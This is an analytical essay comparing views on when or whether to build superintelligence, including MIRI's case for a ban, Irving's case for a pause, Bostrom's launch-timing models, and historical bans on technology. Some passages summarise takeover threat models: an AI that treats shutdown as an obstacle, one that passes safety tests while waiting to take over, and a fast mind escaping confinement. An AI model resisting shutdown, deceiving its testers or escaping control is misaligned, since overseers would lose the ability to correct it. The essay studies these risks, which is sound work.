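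Ord argues that historians can show that progress has made lives better without showing that it is good to have more of it sooner. He does not argue that progress is bad, and he leaves open which kind of ending is more likely.

This weakens Bostrom's initial case for haste. A second of delay loses 10²⁹ lives only if the end date is fixed. If the end date shifts with progress, a delay gives humanity extra time at today's quality of life without reducing what follows.

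Ord's simple example does leave out the benefit that Trammell and Aschenbrenner rely on, which is less time spent in danger. If the state risk is 0.1 percent a year and the future is worth a million years like the present one, avoiding one year of that risk is worth about 1,000 such years, while the skipped year itself is worth only one.

If the main danger is instead the step risk of superintelligence, advancing or delaying everything by a year doesn't change the risk, because safety research speeds up or slows down along with AI. A delay reduces the risk only if it holds back AI while safety research continues.

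### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. He explains the change in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares. He writes that he spent several years as an accelerationist before he recognised "that AI alignment didn't come free". Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to have.

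If a superintelligence would turn out well without much special effort, each year of delay would only prolong the other dangers. But if alignment takes long and difficult work, an AI built in a hurry would deliver none of the benefits people were hurrying to get. Yudkowsky came to believe that the risk from the transition, p in the formula for survival, is very high unless people prepare for it.

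Yudkowsky and Soares still hope for superintelligence and would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never built it. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy because humanity can also build it later, and properly. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, is among those who do believe it is now or never, and expects a pause to end the investment boom that drives AI. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, doubts that people would forget about something so valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that many people will die during a delay by saying that a rogue superintelligence would kill those same people, and that medical research can continue without one.

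### Why they expect extinction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, sets out the reasoning step by step in *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky, Soares and four colleagues.

People who hold this view expect AI to pass human ability and keep improving, because computers are much faster than brains and AI will increasingly do AI research. They also think any system that can complete long, difficult projects will behave as if it has goals. Like a chess program, it will keep working toward some outcome and get around obstacles, whether or not it has desires like a person's. A person who tries to switch it off or change its goals is an obstacle. Humans also use land, energy and materials that would help with almost any goal. So unless its goals include human welfare, a system far more capable than people would probably take control and leave humans nothing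 to live on, even without malice.

MIRI thinks nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals. Engineers train a modern system until it behaves well instead of writing goals into it, and they cannot reliably check what it has learned to aim for. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured humans who passed on their genes but produced people who like sweet and fatty food even when it harms them.

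MIRI thinks tests cannot establish whether an AI is trustworthy, because while an AI is too weak to take over, a trustworthy system and an untrustworthy one that is waiting for its chance would behave alike. Engineers usually make new technology safe by letting it fail and fixing what went wrong, but they might not survive an AI takeover.

The argument about testing is hard to answer. The comparison with evolution is weaker, because developers can check the results and adjust the training, and MIRI grants that deep learning is less random than natural selection. But neither argument can establish a precise probability of extinction. MIRI's research leadership puts it at "upward of 90%" unless governments act aggressively and soon. Some of the experts MIRI quotes are less sure. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said he would tell governments that the risk was 10% over 20 years,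 but later said he actually thought it was above 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, gave a range of 10% to 90% in 2023.

MIRI wants a worldwide ban. It thinks rules in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough, since a superintelligence would be just as deadly whoever built it. As a first step, it proposes that governments create an "off switch" by tracking the relevant computer chips, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and agreeing on how to order a shutdown. MIRI's policy *Summary* also recommends restricting the publication of methods that would let people build superintelligence with far less computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares have drafted a treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and describe many of its numerical limits as guesses.

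The delay could be very long. MIRI can easily imagine the research taking several generations, and it doubts that a well-funded crash programme would succeed, because too few people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one. The supplement attributes the difficulty to the limits of human ability. According to *Why would making humans smarter help?*, alignment looks solvable in principle, but the belief of people at today's level of intelligence that they have solved it is only weak evidence that they have.

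Yudkowsky therefore hopes that biotechnology will produce more intelligent people, who could then solve the problem. tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, describes this as his main solution once AI has been delayed. He argues that hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would reduce existential risk, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest. This makes enhancement plausible but doesn't show that it would come in time. If it works only on embryos, the first enhanced researchers are at least 20 years away. They might also find easier ways to build superintelligence, so the ban would have to hold while the people it restrains become more capable.

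Yudkowsky and Soares do not think a ban can hold indefinitely. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they expect researchers will eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or somebody will get around the controls. Humanity will then either go extinct or find its way into a world with smarter beings. So they agree that a safe transition is probably necessary eventually, but deny that it has to come soon.

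### A less certain case for a pause

A person can support a halt without thinking that extinction is nearly certain. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is now chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a TIME essay published on 3 October, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent and called for a pause now. He does not claim that the figure is precise. It reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. He thinks that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

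Irving had explained his doubts in a June interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026). The leading companies plan to train good character into their models, use AI to help supervise other AI, and monitor the results. He thinks this could work, but he doesn't think anyone has a strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from systems that aren't yet superintelligent.

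His example of what can go wrong is Sparrow, an experimental chatbot at Google DeepMind. Its developers had trained it to answer factual questions without racist remarks, and it did so fairly well. When they later trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. They could see the failure and correct it, which might not be possible with a superintelligence.

Irving's reason for acting now creates a difficulty, because if nobody can settle the disagreements in time, people might know no more at the end of a pause than at the start. He hopes theory can help by showing mathematically that certain training methods would work or fail above human level. Even a negative result would be useful, because developers would know which methods to abandon.

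Knowing whether present methods work could greatly improve the odds of survival. Suppose these methods are equally likely to give a 95 percent or a 5 percent chance of survival, so building now gives 50 percent overall. Suppose also that a ten-year pause, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, would reveal which figure is right. If the methods work, people go ahead. If not, they keep looking until they find methods that give a 50 percent chance. Overall survival rises to about 72 percent, minus the background risk during the further search.

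Irving admits that a pause would delay stronger models, which would do more things and do them more cheaply. He thinks a pause is still worthwhile, partly because businesses have barely begun to use existing models and could go on finding uses for them for years.

### When a delay makes humanity safer

A delay lowers the total risk only if it reduces the danger of the transition by more than the danger it adds. Let p be the risk if the transition happens now, h the yearly background risk and T the years of extra waiting. By the formula for survival, p has to fall by more than

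(1 − p) × (exp(hT) − 1)

For a wait of 50 years, this gives the following minimum reductions, in percentage points:

| Risk of a transition now | Background risk 0.02% a year | Background risk 0.1% a year | Background risk 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2.6 | 32.4 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 4.6 | impossible |

The required improvement is small when an immediate transition would probably be fatal, because there is little chance of survival to lose by waiting. Someone who accepts MIRI's 90 percent estimate should therefore favour a long delay even if the present world is quite dangerous. At Irving's 50 percent, waiting is still worthwhile unless the background risk is very high. With a 10 percent risk from the transition and a background risk of 1 percent a year, no amount of preparation could make up for 50 years of waiting. The table assumes that the background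 risk stays constant, but it could rise, because a ban on superintelligence alone would not stop other dangerous technology from advancing.

Delay improves the chance of survival only if p rises, and time alone does not raise it. If p stayed at Irving's 50 percent through a fifty-year delay, an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year would lower the chance of survival to 47.6 percent. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to restrain AI from progress in making it safe and from the ability to judge how risky it is, and a ban directly provides only restraint.

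*AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the time gained by a pause would be largely wasted. Much alignment research also makes AI more capable, so a freeze on capabilities research may stop alignment research too. As evidence, the post cites the period before OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on and, by the post's account, their theoretical work was poor.

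That period is a poor guide to a pause that began today, because researchers would now have very capable models to study, provided the rules let them. But the objection still applies to a ban strict enough to stop most experiments, and MIRI's reply to it has a drawback. If weak systems reveal little about how a superintelligence would behave, researchers lose less by giving up experiments, but they also have less to learn from during the halt. Solving alignment in that time would then depend heavily on theory or on enhanced humans, and neither has yet produced a method for aligning a superintelligence.

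MIRI points out that a cautious project that halts voluntarily does nothing to stop a reckless one. If the reckless project is close behind, a pause that binds only careful developers would barely delay the transition and would leave it to less careful ones, so p could rise.

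## The view that the transition can be avoided

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop superintelligence, but they expect any ban to fail eventually, so they still plan for a transition. Others think humanity may never have to go through one, perhaps because they believe that superintelligence is impossible or very far off, or that governments could prevent it. Either belief is comforting only if humanity can also survive without superintelligence. These claims need separate arguments, and some are much easier to defend than others.

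### Whether superintelligence might never arrive

In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also considered what people would see if it were never going to arrive. He wrote that the mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle might be right that machines cannot have minds, or that brains might be far more powerful than they look. At a workshop in 1992, most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power within ten to forty years. A minority suspected that each neuron does much more computing than researchers generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak.

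If so, Vinge thought, hardware would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. The world would have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress.

David Thorstad, the critic of the time of perils hypothesis, makes a narrower claim. According to Riley Harris's summary of the paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad thinks AI is unlikely to become many times more intelligent than the cleverest human within years or even months, though stronger evidence could change this assessment.

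One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. Moore's law, the rough rule that hardware capacity doubles every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept putting in more money and people. By one estimate, research productivity fell eighteen-fold over that period. Progress may also stall at a bottleneck, since a system that needs several components can improve only as fast as the slowest one. Physical and financial limits may eventually stop progress altogether.

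Thorstad also argues that adding more hardware yields smaller and smaller gains in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, each doubling of hardware has brought roughly the same gain in performance, so a 33 million-fold increase, or about 25 doublings, brings about 25 such gains. In chess, however, such gains were enough to take programs from amateur play to beating every human.

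The Moore's law figure can also support the other side. If hardware doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it doubled between 21 and 22 times while the effort needed to keep up that pace rose 18-fold, or about 14 percent per doubling. If AI does the research and each doubling of hardware increases useful research by more than 14 percent, progress speeds up even though the problems get harder. Twice the hardware can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none is cleverer. Bottlenecks could still hold them back, because new chips need factories, which take years to build.

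A commenter on Harris's summary made a similar point using economic models in which growth keeps accelerating despite diminishing returns, as long as AI can do most useful work. Someone defending the paper replied that Thorstad never called diminishing returns decisive. He gives them as one reason for doubt and asks for an argument strong enough to overcome it. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that greater intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, but Thorstad didn't find a strong enough argument in his work. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater talent for design led to the computer. Thorstad answers that this shows the relation holding at one point, while an intelligence explosion requires it to hold as intelligence keeps increasing.

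Events up to 2026 count heavily against Vinge's account of failure. Hardware did not level off in the early 2000s, and AI now speeds up the work of improving AI. In November 2026 the research organisation METR published an assessment of this speed-up at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) takes the assessment as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. Jurkovic cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's comparison with *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress that reaches the present speed-up only around March 2027. Searle's argument about machine understanding may still be correct, but a machine can do research without understanding in Searle's sense.

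Forecasters still disagree about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028, and he thinks some people are overreacting by expecting superintelligence in 2027.

METR's assessment is the kind of evidence that Thorstad asked for, because it shows AI contributing to its own improvement. Like the Turing example, though, it describes one point on the path, and the speed-up could fade as bottlenecks appear. So it is still reasonable to doubt how far an intelligence explosion would go, but no longer to dismiss the possibility for lack of evidence. This doubt gives little reason to think the transition can be avoided, because it would still happen if AI took thirty years instead of thirty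 months to far surpass human ability.

### Whether people could prevent it

Vinge thought that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that work towards it would continue even if every government were terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings a large economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

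Vinge also expected safety measures to fail. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and using only their results. Vinge replied that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually escape. He thought strict built-in rules would fail too, because they would make a machine less capable and competitors would prefer machines without them.

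Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had similar fears but came to the opposite conclusion. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were in one respect more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and large installations, whereas a small group with the right knowledge might be able to make something that copies itself. He therefore proposed relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them. He wanted international inspection to enforce it, and scientists to swear an oath like the one doctors take and refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction.

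Joy's main precedent was biological weapons. The United States renounced them unilaterally in 1969, and most states agreed to do the same in a convention that opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. Most countries did give up the technology, as Joy hoped, but Vinge would have expected a superpower to cheat as the Soviet Union did.

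Nuclear testing has a similarly mixed record. The nuclear powers stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The 1963 treaty lasted longer. Its parties gave up tests in the atmosphere but continued them underground, and France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere for years.

Restraint has worked better in biology. In 1974 scientists voluntarily paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different organisms, and resumed them once they had agreed on safety rules. Many countries forbid human cloning and the editing of genes that children would inherit. After the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and other scientists did not rush to follow him.

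These cases refute the claim that a ban only lets someone else develop the technology. But they mostly involve things that states could give up without losing much. Biological weapons are hard to aim, underground nuclear tests served most of the purposes of open-air ones, and cloning gives a country no advantage over its rivals. Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel to superintelligence because they bring a large military advantage, and the main powers have kept theirs. Restraint has only limited their spread. Nine states have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. Limiting superintelligence to a few states would be a poor result if, as MIRI believes, a single badly aligned system could kill everyone.

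A government that shared MIRI's belief would see no advantage in winning the race. This weakens Vinge's argument about the final step but not about the earlier steps, because each stronger system is useful until one is fatal, and rivals may disagree about where the danger begins.

AI is easier to control than Joy's technologies in one way, Carlsmith points out, because the most advanced AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something physical to watch. Algorithms are harder to control, because research is difficult to monitor and better algorithms let any chips that escape the controls do more. Suppose a rogue state has hidden 1 percent of the computing power needed to build a superintelligence. If algorithmic progress halves the requirement every year, the state has enough in under seven years. If the treaty also restricts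 research, so that halving takes five years, the state needs about 33 years. On these assumptions the treaty could delay superintelligence by decades, but only by policing research as well as chips, much as Joy proposed.

Governments would also have to want such a treaty. Alexander (2026) recalls in *Against SURA* that, until about 2023, AI safety advocates generally thought a global pause had a slim chance. They became more hopeful after ChatGPT drew public attention to the subject. Alexander describes a plan for a global pause lasting decades, in which people either prepare for superintelligence or "fortify" the pause so it can continue indefinitely. He supports working for it but wants a fallback in case the race continues. That seems right, since the historical record shows that prevention is possible but not that it is likely.

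### Living without superintelligence

Even among people who want a ban, few want humanity to do without superintelligence permanently. H.F., a contributor to the EA Forum, once argued for this in a post. H.F. imagined humans remaining the dominant intelligent species for more than 10,000 years, without AGI, major life extension or any attempt to redesign human nature, and asked why people could not simply accept the human condition. In January 2024, after discussing the post with readers, H.F. added a note saying that a permanent stall in technology no longer seemed realistic. This concession was about whether people could stop the technology, not whether they could live without it.

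In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk on long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) called the singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe, but he also asked what would follow if programmers never learned to make good use of powerful hardware. Huge software projects would fail, demand for better chips would fall, and manufacturers would slow down even without reaching a physical limit. He called this the Age of Failed Dreams and pictured old enthusiasts in 2040 asking where the singularity was.

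He then described what might come after it:

- **A Return to MADness.** The name refers to mutually assured destruction, the policy of deterring a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate in kind. Environmental stress pushes nations back into a nuclear standoff, which ends in a war that lasts one "bad afternoon". The survivors dwindle to extinction.
- **The Golden Age.** Population declines peacefully to about three billion, education spreads and everyone reaches a high standard of living. Vinge hoped for research into longer lives here, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to look after the future.
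- **The Wheel of Time.** Civilisation falls and recovers again and again, and archaeologists become heroes because they can recover lost tools.

According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, Vinge thought the Wheel of Time was the most probable of these. In his notes he admitted that almost nothing is known about such cycles, except that the worst of them could kill everyone. A civilisation that rebuilt its computers after each collapse would face the choice about superintelligence again each time. Even the Golden Age only postpones the transition, since Vinge thought humanity would probably become something greater anyway over tens of thousands of years.

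He worried most that humanity has only one world to learn from. A study that follows thousands of people can show the risks of different diets, but nobody can compare thousands of civilisations to see which policies are fatal. He concluded that self-sufficient settlements away from Earth are the best hope for long-term survival. They would keep some people out of reach of a disaster on Earth and, over time, provide many separate histories to compare.

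Settling more than one world could protect humanity considerably. With a catastrophe risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would survive 1,000 years on average on a single world. Suppose instead that it lives on two worlds, each with that risk, that their disasters are independent, and that survivors on one need a century to resettle the other. Humanity then dies out only if the remaining world fails during that century, and it survives a little over 6,000 years on average. More worlds would extend this much further.

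The weak point is the assumption that the worlds face independent risks. A war between them could destroy them all, and so could a superintelligence built on one that then spread to the others. Adding settlements can't reduce the total risk below the risk of such a shared disaster. Vinge conceded that cheap access to space is very close to a weapon of mass destruction. He also made clear that he wasn't proposing settlement as a way to evade the singularity. Settlement is a remedy for a world that has nuclear weapons and no superintelligence, and it would require a lot of new technology, so a society that stops all progress couldn't achieve it.

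Critics of a halt can still argue that it only postpones extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that any constant risk is eventually fatal, but the length of the postponement matters a great deal. Humanity's half-life is the time it takes for the chance of survival to fall to 50 percent. At a constant risk, it equals 0.693 divided by the yearly risk.

| Yearly extinction risk | Half-life | Wait that costs as much survival as a transition with 10 percent risk |
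|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 690 years | about 105 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,900 years | about 1,050 years |
| 1 in 870,000 | about 600,000 years | about 92,000 years |

If the annual risk of extinction is 1 in 1,000, the objection that a halt merely postpones extinction is strong. A halt that began today would probably end in extinction before the year 3000, and a transition with a 10 percent risk would be no more dangerous than a century of waiting. If the annual risk is 1 in 870,000, the estimated upper limit for natural causes, humanity's half-life is about twice as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. It would be strange to reject a halt that long as mere postponement in favour of a technology that might kill everyone within a few years.

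But a ban on superintelligence does not by itself reduce the risk to the natural level. People would also have to remove nearly all the other human-made risks, through measures such as disarmament, pathogen control or Vinge's settlements, and those risks may grow. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects the risk of forgoing superintelligence to increase as other powerful technologies appear. If the yearly risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and doubles every century, the half-life is about 250 years, compared with 690 if the risk stays constant.

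Someone who takes the impersonal view would not accept a permanent halt even at the lowest risk in the table. At an extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, humanity would last 870,000 years on average. If a successful transition led to a billion years of good life, a 1 percent chance of success would be worth ten million years on average, more than ten times as much. On this view a halt is worthwhile only as a delay, so it matters that people can end it.

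### Whether a halt would last for ever

Bostrom has worried since at least 2023 that humanity might overshoot and never build AGI. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* describes an interview with the website UnHerd in which he spent most of the time on existential risk, then raised this possibility, which he thought unlikely. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* quotes him as saying that never building AGI would be "tragic" and that alarm about AI could turn into a "social stampede". A permanent ban would be a form of the "technological arrest" that he listed among existential disasters in 2002. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom notes that the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no time limit, although both seem to want superintelligence eventually.

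In a post of 30 November 2026, wolajacy gives an economic reason for the same fear. Two forces drive AI, wolajacy argues: slow improvement in hardware and rapid growth in investment. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, and investors are easily frightened. A pause would therefore probably cause an AI winter, a period of little funding, and restarting would be difficult. Only hardware improvement would still drive AI, and wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

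The loss of momentum seems more likely to delay the transition for a long time than to prevent it permanently. Suppose that spending falls to a hundredth of its present level and never recovers. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the smaller budget would buy as much as today's after about 13 years. The delay would be longer if the lack of AI spending also slowed hardware progress, as happens in Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams. If doubling took ten years, catching up would take about 66 years. Earlier AI winters, in the 1970s and late 1980s, ended when the technology became promising again, and investors now know much more about what AI can do than they did during those winters.

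Grace doubts that people would forget anything so valuable. In her post of 10 November, she finds the fear of a permanent stop so odd that she wonders whether she is missing something. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also points out that the fear assumes people today are so much more capable of acting on their own behalf than their descendants will be that they should make huge sacrifices to keep the decision for themselves. She adds that the stakes of too much regulation are tiny compared with those of too little.

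Her argument works well against the idea that humanity would lose interest, but people can remember a technology and still forbid it. The scientists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 wanted to resume it and knew which safety problems they had to deal with first. The bans on cloning people and editing inherited genes have moral as well as practical grounds, and it is unclear whether governments will ever lift them. A halt to AI would resemble the 1974 pause if it had a stated purpose and a test for ending it, but it might resemble the bans if it grew out of general revulsion at AI and had large institutions to enforce it.

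Still, a ban has to survive year after year, just as humanity does. If a ban has a 1 percent chance each year of lapsing or being repealed, it lasts a century on average and has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. For a ban to be permanent, that yearly chance has to keep falling toward zero. This should discourage anyone who hopes to avoid superintelligence forever, and it should reassure Bostrom.

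The danger that humanity dies out before the ban ends is easier to estimate. If the annual extinction risk h and the annual chance r that the ban ends are both constant, the probability that extinction comes first is h / (h + r). With h at 0.1 percent and r at 1 percent, this probability is about 9 percent. If the ban is ten times as durable, so that r is also 0.1 percent, it rises to 50 percent. A very durable ban is therefore dangerous in a world that has not dealt with its other risks. But a ban that ends easily may end because someone has evaded it, and then the least cautious developer builds superintelligence first.

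## The view that people now alive should want speed

Almost everyone who voted for a century-long ban on superintelligence would die before it ended. Their deaths would make little difference to humanity's survival, since other people would take their place, but would matter a great deal to them. In a 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom works out which launch date would be best for everyone now alive if all they wanted was long and good lives for themselves.

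### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for some months, with a daily chance of death that keeps rising. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds it brings many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how much the patient dislikes risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Several critics of AI development have compared it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks this misdescribes the alternative to developing AI, because someone who refuses to play roulette is in no danger.

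This view treats ordinary mortality as a disease that kills about 170,000 people a day. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. He expects an aligned superintelligence to find cures for all diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

He considers the question only from the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view to later work. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether the world is a computer simulation and whether digital minds have moral status.

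The comparison with surgery fails on consent. A patient can refuse the operation, but a company that launches superintelligence risks the lives of people who never agreed to it.

### The 97 percent threshold

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would lower everyone's yearly chance of death to about 0.07 percent, the rate for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. If that rate stayed constant, people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

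Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises average remaining life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent

The 96 percent threshold shows only that, on these assumptions, launching immediately would give people a longer life expectancy than never launching. It is not a recommendation to accept that much risk. A launch with a 90 percent risk meets the threshold, because it gives people 140 years on average instead of 40. But if one more year of safety work would halve the risk, waiting would give them about 750.

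The result also depends on a very large gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if life afterwards were also twice as good. Bostrom notes that Charles Jones likewise found that people should tolerate much more risk from AI if it lowers mortality.

An average doesn't show how years of life are distributed. Bostrom says in a footnote that x could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If superintelligence were certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years, which passes the test. A shared gamble that gave everyone a 3 percent chance of surviving for 1,400 years would have the same average, but most people would see an important moral difference between the two.

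The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome. A failed launch could instead leave people alive under a cruel AI or a cruel ruler who controls one. If the average failure counted as minus 700 years, half as bad as success is good, the threshold would drop to 65 percent. But some failures might be milder than death, and Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

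### How long to wait

A choice between now and never leaves out the most plausible option, which is to launch later and more safely. Bostrom's next model supposes that people die at a constant rate until the launch and that safety work steadily reduces the danger of launching. Average remaining life with a launch after t years is

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀ × exp(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second is the chance that a person lives to see the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the length of life afterwards. The symbols mean the following:

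- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).

Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the best waiting time:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

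If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

If an initial risk of 20 percent falls by 10 percent a year, it is 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. Then r is 0.105, the expression in brackets is 1.074, and its logarithm is 0.071. Dividing the logarithm by r gives 0.67 years, or about eight months.

Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is 18.6 percent in this example. Waiting another year at that point would make the launch about two percentage points safer, but deaths during that year would remove a similar share of the possible benefit.

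The formula gives these waiting times for other cases:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If a year of work removes only a hundredth of the risk, waiting loses more lives than it saves unless the risk is extremely high. If a year removes nine-tenths of it, the work is soon finished. The longest waits come in between, when each year brings a worthwhile improvement but a lot of danger remains. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the longest wait is about 3.3 years, which occurs if the risk falls by about a quarter each year.

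The figure of 1,400 years of life after the launch decides the choice between launching now and never launching, but it matters much less to the timing. Raising it to a million years only shortens the eight-month wait to about five months, although some readers thought it would make the answer "launch immediately" in nearly every case. Lowering it changes the wait more, and if people could expect only 60 years after the launch, they should wait almost 11 years.

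The death rate is a more serious problem. At 2.5 percent a year, about 200 million of the world's 8.3 billion people would die in the first year. The real number is about 62 million, or 0.75 percent, based on 170,000 deaths a day. Bostrom's constant rate gives the right average lifespan, but most people die in old age, and the model moves many of those deaths into the next few years. With the real rate, the wait in the example rises from eight months to about 11 years, or a little less after allowing for the ageing of people now alive. This doesn't overturn the argument that delay leads to more deaths, but overstating those deaths threefold makes short delays look much more harmful than they are.

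### Patience, risk and who is waiting

The first complication Bostrom adds is discounting, or giving benefits less weight the later they come. At 3 percent a year, a year of life counts for half as much if it is about 23 years away. Discounting therefore removes most of the value of the centuries that superintelligence might add, but barely reduces the weight given to the danger of dying soon. In the example, this raises the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years.

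A better life after the launch, by contrast, favors launching sooner. If life afterwards is twice as good, with the same discounting, it becomes best to launch at once. This effect is limited because people can enjoy the better life only if the launch succeeds. Even if life afterwards were infinitely good, they should launch immediately only if the risk was below about 34 percent. A large enough improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, which then favors an earlier launch because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life.

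Many people are also averse to gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom represents this aversion with a parameter that is zero for someone who cares only about the average outcome and larger for someone more cautious. Drawing on studies in health economics, he uses 0.26 as his middle value and 0.35 as his high one. With the middle value, the best wait in the last example rises from zero to about a year.

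That is a small change, and it may understate how cautious people are. With a parameter of 0.26 and no discounting, the highest risk of death at which launching now is better than never launching drops only from 97 to 93 percent. Someone would turn down a 20 percent risk of death in return for a life 35 times as long only if their parameter were about 0.94 or higher. Many people probably would turn it down. The studies measured how people value lifespans of ordinary length, so their results may not apply well to a thousand extra years.

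Safety tests help because developers can use the results to decide when to launch. In Bostrom's model, the risk is at first equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and nobody knows which. Developers run a new test whenever safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five. Before any safety work, a single pass would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50 to about 20 percent, and a single failure would raise it to about 80. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and to keep working after repeated failures.

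Such tests would be valuable if they existed. But an AI that behaved well only until it could take over, as MIRI fears, would pass them all, so passing would be almost no evidence of safety. Bostrom assumes this problem away in his model, where dangerous systems fail the tests most of the time.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the original example, with its 20 percent risk falling by a tenth each year, someone with 70 years left should wait 5.4 years. Someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch, even if the risk were as high as 48 percent. Poor and unhappy people also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom therefore argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice do, is a reason for an earlier launch.

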